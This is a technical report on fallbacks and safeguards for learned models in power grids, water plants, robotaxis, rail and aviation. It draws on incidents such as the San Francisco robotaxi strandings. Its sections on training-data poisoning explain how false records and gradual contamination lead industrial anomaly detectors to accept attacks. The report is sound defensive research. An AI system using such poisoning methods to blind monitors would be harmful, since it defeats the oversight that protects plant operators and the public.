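For more than a century, railways have dealt with failures by stopping trains, so their signals turn red when equipment fails. A stopped train is usually safe, but not if it stands in a hot tunnel for hours.

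A stopped car is fairly safe on a hard shoulder, but in a motorway lane it is an obstacle. A driver approaching it at 30 metres a second travels 45 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time and another 56 metres while braking. The automated car may also be unable to choose where it stops. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) distinguishes a stop that the driving system plans from one that happens because its computer has lost power. Both can leave the car in its lane, so it needs separately powered brakes and, preferably, enough separate steering to pull off the road.

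If a system essential to flight fails, its fallback has to last until the aircraft lands. That can take three hours or more, because airlines fly some twin-engine aircraft that far from the nearest suitable airport. A model that only suggests a more economical route can switch off without a fallback.

A water plant can often stop for a few hours while customers use stored water, and staff can then run it by hand. A grid cannot pause in this way, because generation has to match consumption every second. A general shutdown is the harm that grid operators are trying to prevent, and recovery is slow because most power stations need outside power to start. Spain and Portugal lost power around midday on 28 April 2025, and restoring nearly all of it took until the next morning.

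| Sector | Can it stop? | Fallback without the learned model | How long the fallback has to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | No | Conventional relays and controllers, then disconnecting some customers | Until staff have repaired and checked the model |
| Water | Yes, while stored water lasts | Fixed settings or manual operation | Hours to weeks |
| Road | Yes, but not anywhere | Braking, then leaving the traffic | Until the car is out of the way |
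| Rail | Usually | Automatic braking, then running slowly | Until the train reaches a station |
| Air | Only after landing | Simpler flight controls and the pilots | Up to several hours |

### A relay's two opposite failures

A protective relay can fail to trip its circuit breaker when there is a fault, or trip it when there is none. Protection engineers call resistance to the first failure "dependability" and resistance to the second "security". Security in this sense does not mean protection against intruders.

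If the relay fails to trip, the short circuit continues until a backup relay further away responds, typically a few tenths of a second later, and disconnects a larger area. If the relay trips when there is no fault, a healthy line goes out of service and its power moves to other lines. On 14 August 2003, in an incident that involved no learned model, a relay in Ohio responded to heavy load and low voltage as if they were a short circuit and tripped a line. The failures that followed blacked out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario.

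Making one failure rarer tends to make the other more common. Suppose a relay misses 1% of the faults on its own line and trips wrongly in 2% of disturbances elsewhere. (Both figures are invented.) Engineers can combine several relays, with these results if the relays make mistakes independently:

| Rule for tripping | Faults missed | Wrong trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 4% |
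| Both of two | 2% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Voting among copies of one neural network gains little, because the copies share the same flaws. It is better to pair the network with a conventional relay. If disconnecting a line would overload neighbouring lines, the engineer might require both to agree before the line is disconnected. If a missed fault would wreck a generator, a signal from either one should be enough to disconnect it.

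If a trip requires the neural network and the conventional relay to agree, a network that gives no answer would block every trip. The Georgia Tech classifier gave no answer on an unfamiliar fault. If the network has not answered by its deadline, the relay therefore has to be able to decide alone.

### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage lines. During one of them, solar plants stopped delivering about 1,200 megawatts, although the line's protection had cleared the fault within a few hundredths of a second. No learned model was involved. The plants use inverters, which convert solar power to alternating current.

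Investigators attributed about 700 of the 1,200 megawatts lost to inverters that miscalculated the grid's frequency. The true frequency never fell below about 59.87 Hz, but the inverters calculated values below 57 Hz, at which they were set to disconnect immediately. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that temporarily stopped supplying current because the voltage was low.

Such a misreading can happen when a device finds the frequency by timing one cycle of the voltage. If a fault shifts the waveform by 20 degrees during that cycle, the device times 380 degrees instead of 360, and 60 Hz appears to be 60 × 360/380 = 56.8 Hz. With the same shift, timing six cycles would give 59.4 Hz. To remedy the problem, the manufacturer made its inverters wait before tripping on low frequency.

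Disconnecting a single inverter protects the equipment and has little effect on the grid, so it seems like a fail-safe response. But when hundreds of inverters disconnect in response to the same distorted voltage, the grid loses as much power as a large power station produces.

### What the UN rules require of automated cars

When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it must bring itself to a stable, lower-risk state called a mitigated risk condition. This requirement is part of the first global rules for automated driving, which a UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers the same subject under a separate agreement, to which the United States belongs.

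Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that this would take about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation must go through each country's own rule-making process, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

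Some automated driving features rely on a fallback user, a person who must resume driving on request. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the system must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the system must bring the car to a mitigated risk condition. Features without a fallback user must always do this unaided. According to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association SAE, both types of feature must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

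The rules set out when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but not how or where the car should reach it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that expects a full stop with the parking brake on, with examples ranging from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. In another proposal, SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers need not report a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. A robotaxi that stops in a junction with its parking brake on could therefore arguably count as having reached the condition successfully.

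By design, this leaves a lot to the manufacturer's safety case, the documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

Several governments want more detail. In papers from September and October 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom raised questions about the definition of a mitigated risk condition and suggested requirements for cars that do not get the remote support they expect. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed that a car with a fallback user should put itself in this condition if there is too little time to hand over control to that user. The forum may adopt its guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance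 and Interpretation document* (2026).

China's new mandatory standard is more specific about where a car may stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a car whose fallback user fails to take over must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes that unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

Leaving the lane can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres under the car. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit and the company eventually shut down, as Cyprus Mail reported.

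The requirement should keep the car still after any collision until an independent check, such as a person looking at camera images, shows that nobody is under or beside it. It should not ban pulling over entirely, because that is usually better than standing in traffic. Waiting for that check makes the fallback depend on human help again.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They sometimes also request confirmation from a human assistant before crossing.

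Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the outage caused a surge in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some responses so long that the waiting cars added to the congestion. Cars stood in junctions with their hazard lights on.

At 4 p.m., Waymo said it was still serving the city. At 5:46, the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive about a robotaxi blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The company paused the service at 6, and at 8:24 the co-chief executive told Lurie that every car had pulled over or was returning to base. This timeline comes from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report.

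GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises Fast Company's investigation, reports that later hearings and public records showed robotaxis had stood still for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times. People had to clear about 60 robotaxis from the streets by hand, and one robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on those calls.

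Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It said it would send the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders. According to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), the company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had increased its ability to bring in extra staff, but it gave no numbers.

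Critics thought the problem went beyond traffic lights. According to Cyprus Mail, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations. Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Smith also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants free them matters. If the blackout had also taken down the mobile network, the cars might have received no help.

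William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo and argued that letting the cars proceed without confirmation could have resolved the jams. The 7,000 crossings give this view some support. The best evidence would be how often the assistants overruled a car's choice, because if they hardly ever did, the confirmations added delay and little safety. Waymo's account does not include that figure.

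Riggs's argument also doesn't explain why cars waited in junctions. Smith wants the definition of a mitigated risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that pausing in a live lane would not qualify. That seems right. A car that gets no reply within, say, 30 seconds should be able to leave the junction by itself, whatever caused the delay.

### The strandings in July and November 2026

Waymo's update covered only power outages, and the next strandings had other causes. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen robotaxis near the Golden Gate Bridge. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that some stood still so long that their batteries ran flat, and that tow trucks had to remove several. A car with a flat battery cannot move even after the road clears, so the battery limits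 how long stopping remains an acceptable fallback.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and robotaxis blocked junctions again. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there at about 11 a.m.

In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because the software might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Later that month, a storm flooded Atlanta before the weather service had issued a flash flood advisory, one of the inputs that Waymo uses. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a ride in which the car got stuck three times. Remote staff had to reverse it out twice, and the first estimate for roadside help was 54 minutes.

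In December the cars had stood still waiting for people, while in Atlanta one drove into water it should have avoided. Making the software more decisive helps with the first problem but could make the second worse.

### How many people a human fallback needs

The average number of assistants that a human fallback keeps busy is

requests per minute × minutes per request

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A city has 1,000 robotaxis and 20 assistants on duty. Normally each car sends a request every 100 minutes, which takes an assistant 1.5 minutes to handle. In a blackout, each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes, and each request takes 3 minutes because the scene is harder to understand.

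| | Normal | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute, with all cars moving | 10 | 50 |
| Minutes per request | 1.5 | 3 |
| Assistants needed on average | 15 | 150 |
| Assistants on duty | 20 | 20 |
| Cars standing still | About 15 | About 867 |

The five spare assistants are needed in normal conditions because requests arrive irregularly. With 20 on duty, about one request in six has to wait, for 18 seconds on average. With exactly 15, the queue would keep growing.

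During the blackout, 20 assistants can answer only 20/3 = 6.7 requests a minute. Within 20 minutes, more than half the fleet has stopped. The queue eventually levels off because waiting cars send no new requests. By then only 133 cars are still moving, and together they send 133/20 = 6.7 requests a minute, which the assistants can keep up with. The other 867 stand still, and any car that stops after that waits over two hours.

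The company could try to find another 130 assistants, but they would have to start within minutes. It could instead reduce the requests to one per car every 200 minutes, and 15 assistants would be enough. Waymo's outage update also reduces requests, but this removes human checks just when the streets are most confusing. Those checks are imperfect too. Blasting News reports that a remote assistant told a robotaxi to pass a school bus whose warning lights were flashing.

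Another option is to limit the fleet to the 133 cars that 20 assistants can support. The other 867 would have to leave the streets early, because they also need to cross dark junctions to reach the depot.

Blasting News reported in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, and Cyprus Mail put the company's fleet at more than 2,500 cars in December. That is at least 35 cars per assistant, compared with 50 in the example.

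The formula also applies to crews in the street. GSMinfo reports that Cummings puts the average time to resolve a robotaxi delay at about 20 minutes. Clearing 60 cars at that rate takes 20 crew-hours, or two hours for ten crews, not counting the time they spend in the same traffic jam. When company crews are late, police and firefighters do the work. San Francisco's emergency management director told the March hearing that they were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance.

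A water company can run short of people in the same way. Suppose it uses the same learned dosing model at 43 plants, the number K-water has. If the model fails at all of them during a storm, and each plant needs a 30-minute manual dose calculation every hour, the company needs about 22 trained operators at once. A company that plans for one failed plant at a time might employ two.

### Testing fallbacks for simultaneous use

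A capacity plan that assumes independent failures will be far too small. If each of 1,000 cars needs help 1.5% of the time for unrelated reasons, about 15 need it at any moment, and more than 30 hardly ever do. But a blackout gives every car the same reason to request help, so the number of requests can far exceed 30.

The engineer should start with the causes of failure that many units share, count the units each cause could affect, and add up what those units' fallbacks would need at the same time.

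| Sector | Shared cause | What the fallbacks compete for |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Distorted voltage over a wide area | Spare generation |
| Water | A storm, or a fault in a model that many plants use | Trained operators and stored water |
| Road | Blackout, flood or loss of the mobile network | Remote assistants and space to pull over |
| Rail | Loss of signalling communications | Track and platforms |
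| Air | Loss of satellite navigation across a region | Controllers' attention and landing slots |

For the robotaxis, the requirement could be that if all 1,000 cars meet dark signals within ten minutes and half of them lose contact with the assistants, no car blocks a junction or an emergency route for more than two minutes. These numbers are only examples, and the city should help choose the real ones because its fire engines need the road. The company cannot show that it meets this requirement by testing one car at one dark signal, or by citing 7,000 successful crossings on a day when cars blocked the streets.

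The test has to put the whole fleet into fallback at once, at least in simulation, and include the people who answer requests. It should also cover an attacker who deliberately triggers the shared cause, such as by sending every car a false flood warning. Fallbacks that protect each car or inverter separately could then let the attacker stop all of them.

### Returning to service

The model should not automatically regain control when its outputs look normal again. If an intruder caused the failure by falsifying a gauge's readings, they may only have paused. Before the model regains control, someone has to find the cause, remove it and check the process with an independent measurement.

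The process may also need time to recover. By the time the chlorine cut-off closes the outlet, the tank has taken in up to 13 minutes' worth of under-dosed water, about 217 cubic metres. The analyser samples near the start of the tank, so after a restart it could show a good reading while under-dosed water further along was about to leave. Staff have to drain or re-treat that water before they reopen the outlet.

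A model that uses past measurements can still be working from falsified data after an attack ends. If it forecasts demand from the last 24 hours of flow readings, false values can stay in its inputs for up to a day. Operators can replace them with verified readings or keep the fallback running until the false values are more than 24 hours old.

Many units reconnecting at once can cause a second failure. Solar inverters that trip typically wait about five minutes before they reconnect. If 700 megawatts disconnected together and returned in the same minute, the grid would have to absorb that surge. Spreading the return over ten minutes would reduce it to 70 megawatts a minute. Grid operators similarly reconnect customers in blocks after a blackout, because heaters and refrigerators that have been off for hours all start together.

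A robotaxi company can likewise return a few cars at a time and watch how many requests they send. It also needs a condition for when to start. In November 2026, Waymo told San Francisco customers that service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear". That condition is reasonable for one afternoon, but it depends only on the weather. Forecasters expected a very wet winter, and the cars would be no better at handling the next flood.

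California set a stricter condition for freeways. Three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from freeways until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department said similar incidents had occurred in May. Clark reports that Waymo had already paused its highway rides once in 2026 to update how its software handles construction zones. The cars later returned and entered another construction zone, so an installed update is weak evidence that a fault is gone. Before the cars return again, Waymo should have to show the department how they behave in construction zones that its developers did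 not use to design the update.

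## Protecting training data and model updates

An update that fixes one fault can introduce another. In a learned model, the new fault may come from contaminated training data, because retraining on false or mislabelled records changes the model's behaviour even if nobody edits its program.

### How false records get in

Plants usually store their readings in a database called a historian. Developers export the readings, remove the periods when something was wrong and train a model on the rest. False records can get in at every step, even without an attacker.

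Suppose an intruder falsifies the readings from a town's water tank level gauge from 14:00 to 14:30. The operators notice and log the times, but they log them in local time, while the data historian uses universal time. The export script therefore deletes the wrong half-hour, and the attack stays in the data as normal operation. At one reading a second, that leaves 1,800 false records, or about 2% of a day's data. If nobody notices the attack, there is no log entry to work from.

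Faulty preprocessing can do similar damage. If the gauge loses its connection for two hours and a script fills the gap with the last value, the model learns that the level can stay flat while the pump runs, which is the same pattern a frozen gauge produces. An intruder with access to the historian can also alter old readings without disturbing the running plant, so the operators have no reason to suspect a problem.

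In automatic retraining, the software trains a new version of the model on recent readings that nobody has reviewed, usually leaving out those that raised an alarm. Any false readings that the old version missed therefore enter the training data as examples of normal operation.

### Why a detector learns to accept them

Many attack detectors train only on normal data, because plants have plenty of it and few recorded attacks. These detectors learn what normal readings look like and raise an alarm when a new reading differs too much.

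The water level in the tank normally rises by 0.8 metres an hour while the pump runs. Suppose a detector compares each new reading with the most similar record in its training data and raises an alarm if the rates differ by more than 0.3 metres an hour. If the level stays flat while the pump runs, the difference is 0.8 and the alarm sounds. But if the training data includes even one record of this flat level as normal, the difference is zero and the alarm does not sound.

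A detector that compares readings with the average is much harder to mislead. Ten flat records among 1,000 normal ones lower the average from 0.8 to 0.79, and the alarm still sounds.

### Eleven detectors on contaminated data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared eleven detectors in a benchmark released in August. They used 44 signals from SWaT, the water treatment testbed in Singapore, and contaminated the normal training data in three ways:

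- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records and treats them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise slightly disturbs some of the normal records.

Contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training set. For the full set, 1% is about 46 minutes of readings.

The main measure was the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of attacked records that raise an alarm. For most detectors, about 12% of the test records came from attacks, so a useless detector that flags every record would score 0.22. The last column of the table is the clean score minus the largest fall.

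| Detector | What it compares a reading with | Clean F1 | Attacked records missed, clean | Largest fall in F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded nearby training records are | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based | Angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 | 0.20 |
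| Autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | The fifth-closest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | A boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| Principal components (PCA) | The main patterns in which signals vary together | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| Histogram | How common each signal's value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 | 0.76 |
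| Cluster-based | The nearest large cluster | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate the reading | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | An average that ignores extreme records | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 | 0.60 |

Random injection did the most damage. At a 1% injection rate, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.848 to 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.440. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually and reached its lowest score at 10%. Similarity-targeted injection often did less damage at low rates, but at 10% it severely degraded several detectors that rely on nearby records. Feature noise had little effect, which is unsurprising because its typical size was only 15% of each signal's standard deviation.

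The local outlier, angle-based and nearest-neighbour detectors each missed more than about 70% of attacked records under at least one kind of contamination. The LSTM autoencoder's highest miss rate was lower, but Ozbek and colleagues still consider it concerning. The PCA, SVM, histogram, plain autoencoder and robust covariance detectors missed fewer records. The isolation forest performed poorly from the start and changed fairly little. A low miss rate can be misleading because a detector can achieve it by raising far more false alarms.

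Ozbek and colleagues conclude that a detector's score on clean data does not predict its robustness. The five detectors with the best clean scores in their results also had the five largest falls in score. This may be because a detector that follows its training data closely gains the most from good data and loses the most from bad data. A buyer who picks the detector with the highest clean score could therefore end up with one of the most fragile.

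Some of the largest falls may exaggerate the danger from a new attack. For ten of the eleven detectors, the researchers split the records at random, so seconds from the same attack could end up in both the contaminated training data and the test data. The detectors then had to recognise the rest of an attack that they had partly learned as normal. For the LSTM autoencoder, the researchers kept the normal readings in time order but took the false records from the same random split.

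In other ways the test was too easy. After each contamination, the researchers reset the alarm threshold using clean data with correctly labelled attacks, which few operators have. The results could have been worse if that data had contained the same labelling mistakes. The researchers did not optimise any of the contamination to defeat a particular detector, and all of it came from one small testbed.

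Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the SVM for balancing accuracy, robustness and training time. PCA trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for the LSTM autoencoder. But they also cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors especially. PCA's small fall in performance is therefore good evidence that it tolerates careless record-keeping, but only weak evidence that it would withstand a skilled intruder. An operator who can protect the training data well might still prefer the LSTM autoencoder, which misses 20% of attacked records when trained on clean data, compared with 31% for PCA.

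### How the process drifts away from the data

Keeping false records out would be easier if nobody ever had to retrain a model. Drift makes that unrealistic, and it takes a different form in each sector. (The figures in these examples are invented.)

A feeder is a power line that supplies a neighbourhood. Suppose one carries 1.5 megawatts at midday, and over two years 200 homes on it install 5-kilowatt solar inverters. On a sunny day, its midday load can then fall to 0.5 megawatts. Because this change is permanent, a detector that learned the old pattern may raise an alarm every sunny noon.

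Source water changes with the seasons. At the chlorine plant, algae might raise the chlorine demand from 1 milligram per litre in winter to 1.6 in late summer. A model trained on data from November to April may keep the dose at 2, which leaves a residual of 0.4, below the required 0.5. This drift reverses every year, so a model retrained only on the latest three months will no longer fit summer conditions when the next summer arrives. The training data should cover at least a full year.

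If a city turns a traffic lane into a bus lane running the other way overnight, a self-driving car's model of the old layout is wrong on the first morning, before there is any new data to retrain it on. The car therefore has to detect that the road doesn't match the layout its model learned, and slow down or avoid the street.

Drift can also be severe in a controlled testbed. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites an experiment in which the process on one testbed changed so much between two sets of recordings that a detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one until the researchers retrained it.

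### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining keeps a model up to date as conditions drift, but it also gives false records more chances to enter the training data. Suppose a detector accepts readings of a water tank's level within 3 centimetres of its prediction, and each retraining shifts its predictions to match the latest accepted readings. A false offset in the readings can then grow by 3 centimetres with each retraining, and after 14 retrainings it can exceed the 40 centimetres between the tank's normal level and its rim. That takes two weeks if the detector is retrained every night, but more than four years if it is retrained every four months.

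Kravchik and colleagues tested whether such gradual contamination works on SWaT data. They assumed an attacker who controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, and they let the detector retrain only on readings that raised no alarm. When the detector examined two readings at a time, the simpler of their two methods eventually hid all seven attacks. When it examined 30 at a time, the simpler method hid six and the other hid four.

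An earlier study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), more reassuringly found that a similar detector resisted contamination for all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT data. The difference suggests that resistance depends heavily on how engineers set up the detector. Both studies used recorded data, so neither shows what would happen in a running plant. The later study also found that many attacks needed more false data than the original training set contained, which gives operators time to notice.

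The later study's countermeasures are easy to adopt. Contamination became harder with a stricter alarm threshold, with more readings examined at a time, and with two detectors run together, one using short sequences and the other long ones. Examining more readings lowered the average detection score from 0.846 to about 0.83. On artificial data, hiding one attack from both detectors took 62 false sequences, compared with 8 and 5 for the detectors separately.

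A model that is never retrained can't be contaminated by new training data, but it becomes less accurate over time. CISA recommends continuously refining models with new plant data and warns about poisoned data, but doesn't say how often to retrain. The rate of drift limits how long staff can wait between retrainings. If the dosing model's error grows by 0.05 milligrams per litre a month and the plant can tolerate 0.2, staff have to retrain it at least every four months. There is little reason to retrain it every night, and with three retrainings a year, a person can review the data each time.

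### What a new version must pass

The first requirement is provenance, a record of where each piece of training data came from. For every reading, the operator should be able to identify the instrument, the time, the scripts that processed it and whoever labelled it as normal. An assessor can test this by picking 100 training records at random and asking staff to trace each one to its source. CISA similarly advises operators to know where their training data are stored and who can modify them.

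The operator also needs a protected reference set of recordings that no version of the model ever trains on. It should include past attacks, faults and rare conditions, with the true values confirmed by independent measurements. Staff should store it where neither the retraining software nor an employee acting alone can change it. They can add recordings as the plant changes, but they should delete an old one only if the condition it captures can no longer occur.

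A reference set would quickly reveal a collapse like those in the benchmark. It is less reliable against the attacker Kravchik and colleagues studied, who tries to hide one attack without changing the detector's other behaviour, because the set then helps only if it contains something close to that attack. This is another reason to keep a float switch or chlorine cut-off that does not learn from the data.

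Staff should run the old and new versions on the same recorded events and compare the results event by event. If the old version catches 33 of 36 attacks and the new one catches 34, the new one might still miss two attacks that the old one caught, and one of those could overflow a tank. The requirement should be that the new version catches every attack the old one caught, unless an engineer has explained and accepted the loss.

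The new version can then run in the plant without controlling equipment, while staff compare its outputs with those of the version in control. CISA recommends starting on test equipment and moving to production only after sufficient testing. A company with 43 plants should then give the new version control of a few plants first. A short trial can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 1,000 hours, a week at one plant has only a 15% chance of revealing it. Seven plants would need about 18 days to reach a 95% chance, and a trial in June would still provide little evidence of how the new version handles November storms.

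If the new version performs badly, the operator has to restore the old one within a stated time, which must be shorter than the fallback can last. The waterworks can use a fixed chlorine dose for weeks, so a limit of one day is enough. A robotaxi company has less time. If each car takes 20 minutes to restore and the company can handle 100 cars at once, a fleet of 1,000 takes 200 minutes, and cars still waiting should not carry passengers.

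A rollback has to restore everything the old version used, including its preprocessing scripts and alarm thresholds. Old weights will fail if a new script supplies the flow in litres a second instead of cubic metres an hour. The previous version may also be contaminated. If false records entered the archive six months ago, every version trained since then is suspect, so the operator needs older copies and a list of the data used to train each one. If drift has made those copies unusable, the plant has to stay on its fallback.

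Engineers have to redo any proof about a network's outputs when its weights change. In the two-neuron chlorine example, if retraining moves the second neuron's switch-on point from 0.5 to 0.65, the extra dose can reach 0.65, which exceeds the limit of 0.6. The controller should therefore load only weights whose digital fingerprint matches the version engineers verified.

Evidence from a model's operation also goes out of date when the model is retrained. The waterworks needed three years without an under-dosing, and no version will run that long if staff retrain the dosing model every four months. They could count failures across all versions that passed the same checks, but this is weaker evidence because one bad version can be much worse than the average.

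### Who approves an update

Road vehicles have the most detailed rules on software updates. UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) defines software as digital data and instructions, so new weights appear to count as an update. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any system that an authority has approved, and whether earlier test results still apply to the vehicle. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations the developers never meant to alter, so the manufacturer should repeat the tests unless it can show that the earlier results still apply.

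The manufacturer must also record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it passed verification. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the amended version generally requires a separate software identification number for each approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update.

*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's vehicle approval agency (VCA), describes the regulation as based on audits, in which the agency assesses the manufacturer's management system and interviews those involved. Authorities do not inspect every update. A certificate for the management system lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must notify the authority of changes that affect the approved vehicle type's technical performance, and the authority may then require another test report.

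Under the regulation's rollback rule, a car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state after a wireless update fails or stops partway. The rule sets no time limit and does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse.

The new UN rules for automated driving require audited safety management throughout the system's life and virtual test tools that meet credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). More detail on updates may follow, since a May 2026 topic list summarised by GlobalAutoRegs includes "system updates and thresholds".

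Other sectors mostly apply their general rules on technical changes:

| Sector | Who approves a change | What this leaves open for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Grid (US) | The operator, under binding security standards that require testing first for the most critical control systems | The tests cover security controls, not the model's accuracy |
| Water | Usually the utility, under its own procedures | CISA's advice on testing and restoring models is voluntary |
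| Road (UN rules) | The manufacturer, with the authority involved if the change affects the approval | No time limit for withdrawing a bad update |
| Rail (EU) | The company making the change, with an independent assessor if it is significant | Whether retraining counts as significant |
| Air | The authority for major changes, often an approved design organisation for minor ones | How to classify new weights |

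Aviation's approach suits a model that changes rarely. If every retraining needed an authority's approval, an operator might keep an outdated model to avoid the delay. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented for the initial one, because these do not count as substantial modifications. For the dosing model, the provider could specify the permitted data sources, the reference set and the largest acceptable change in dose beforehand. A new version would then need another assessment only if it exceeded those limits.

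## Testing whether the defence meets its requirements

Whoever approves a model or an update, whether an authority or the operator's own engineers, needs evidence that the whole system meets its requirements. Most of that evidence should come from tests in which a failure cannot hurt anyone.

### The order of tests

The progression that CISA recommends, from test equipment to the live plant, begins with quick, low-fidelity tests. In more detail, there are five stages:

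| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether the defence would have noticed past faults and attacks | What would have happened if it had acted |
| Simulation | The effects of each command, including ones too dangerous to try | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Real controllers connected to a simulated plant | Response times, lost messages, the switch to the fallback | Sticking valves and dirty sensors |
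| Operation without authority | False alarms and delays in the real plant | The effects of the model's own commands |
| Limited operation | How the real plant responds to those commands | Rare events, and failures that affect many units at once |

Recorded data does not change in response to the model's actions. If a learned controller would have run a tank's pump ten minutes longer than the original controller did, the recorded level still stops rising when the original controller stopped the pump. Attacks that testers add to a recording have the same limitation. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, altered recorded valve commands and setpoints, but the other recorded readings did not change in response. Blakely could not determine whether this made the attacks easier or harder to detect.

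A simulator does respond, but good results in one may not carry over to a real plant. Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The same procedure generated the attacks for both, and each detector could raise a false alarm on at most 0.1% of normal readings. The table shows the share of attacked readings that the best detector of each type flagged. The established methods are statistical ones such as principal components.

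| Attack | Established, simulator | Established, real | Neural, simulator | Neural, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Related signals changed together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| False oscillation in flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
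| Small changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Replayed readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Someone who had seen only the simulator results might have bought a neural detector for sensor drift and found that it flagged one attacked reading in ten. That could still be enough to notice a long attack. The comparison also doesn't establish that simulation caused the difference, because the two processes were different. The real facility ran steadily almost all the time, and Blakely expects neural methods to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products.

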